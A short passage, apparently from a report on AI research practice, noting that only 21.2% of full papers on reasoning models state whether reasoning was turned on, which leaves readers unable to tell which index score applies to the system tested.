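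Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. An index usually lists a model at one or more specific settings, so readers of most of these papers can't tell which score applies to the system the researchers tested.
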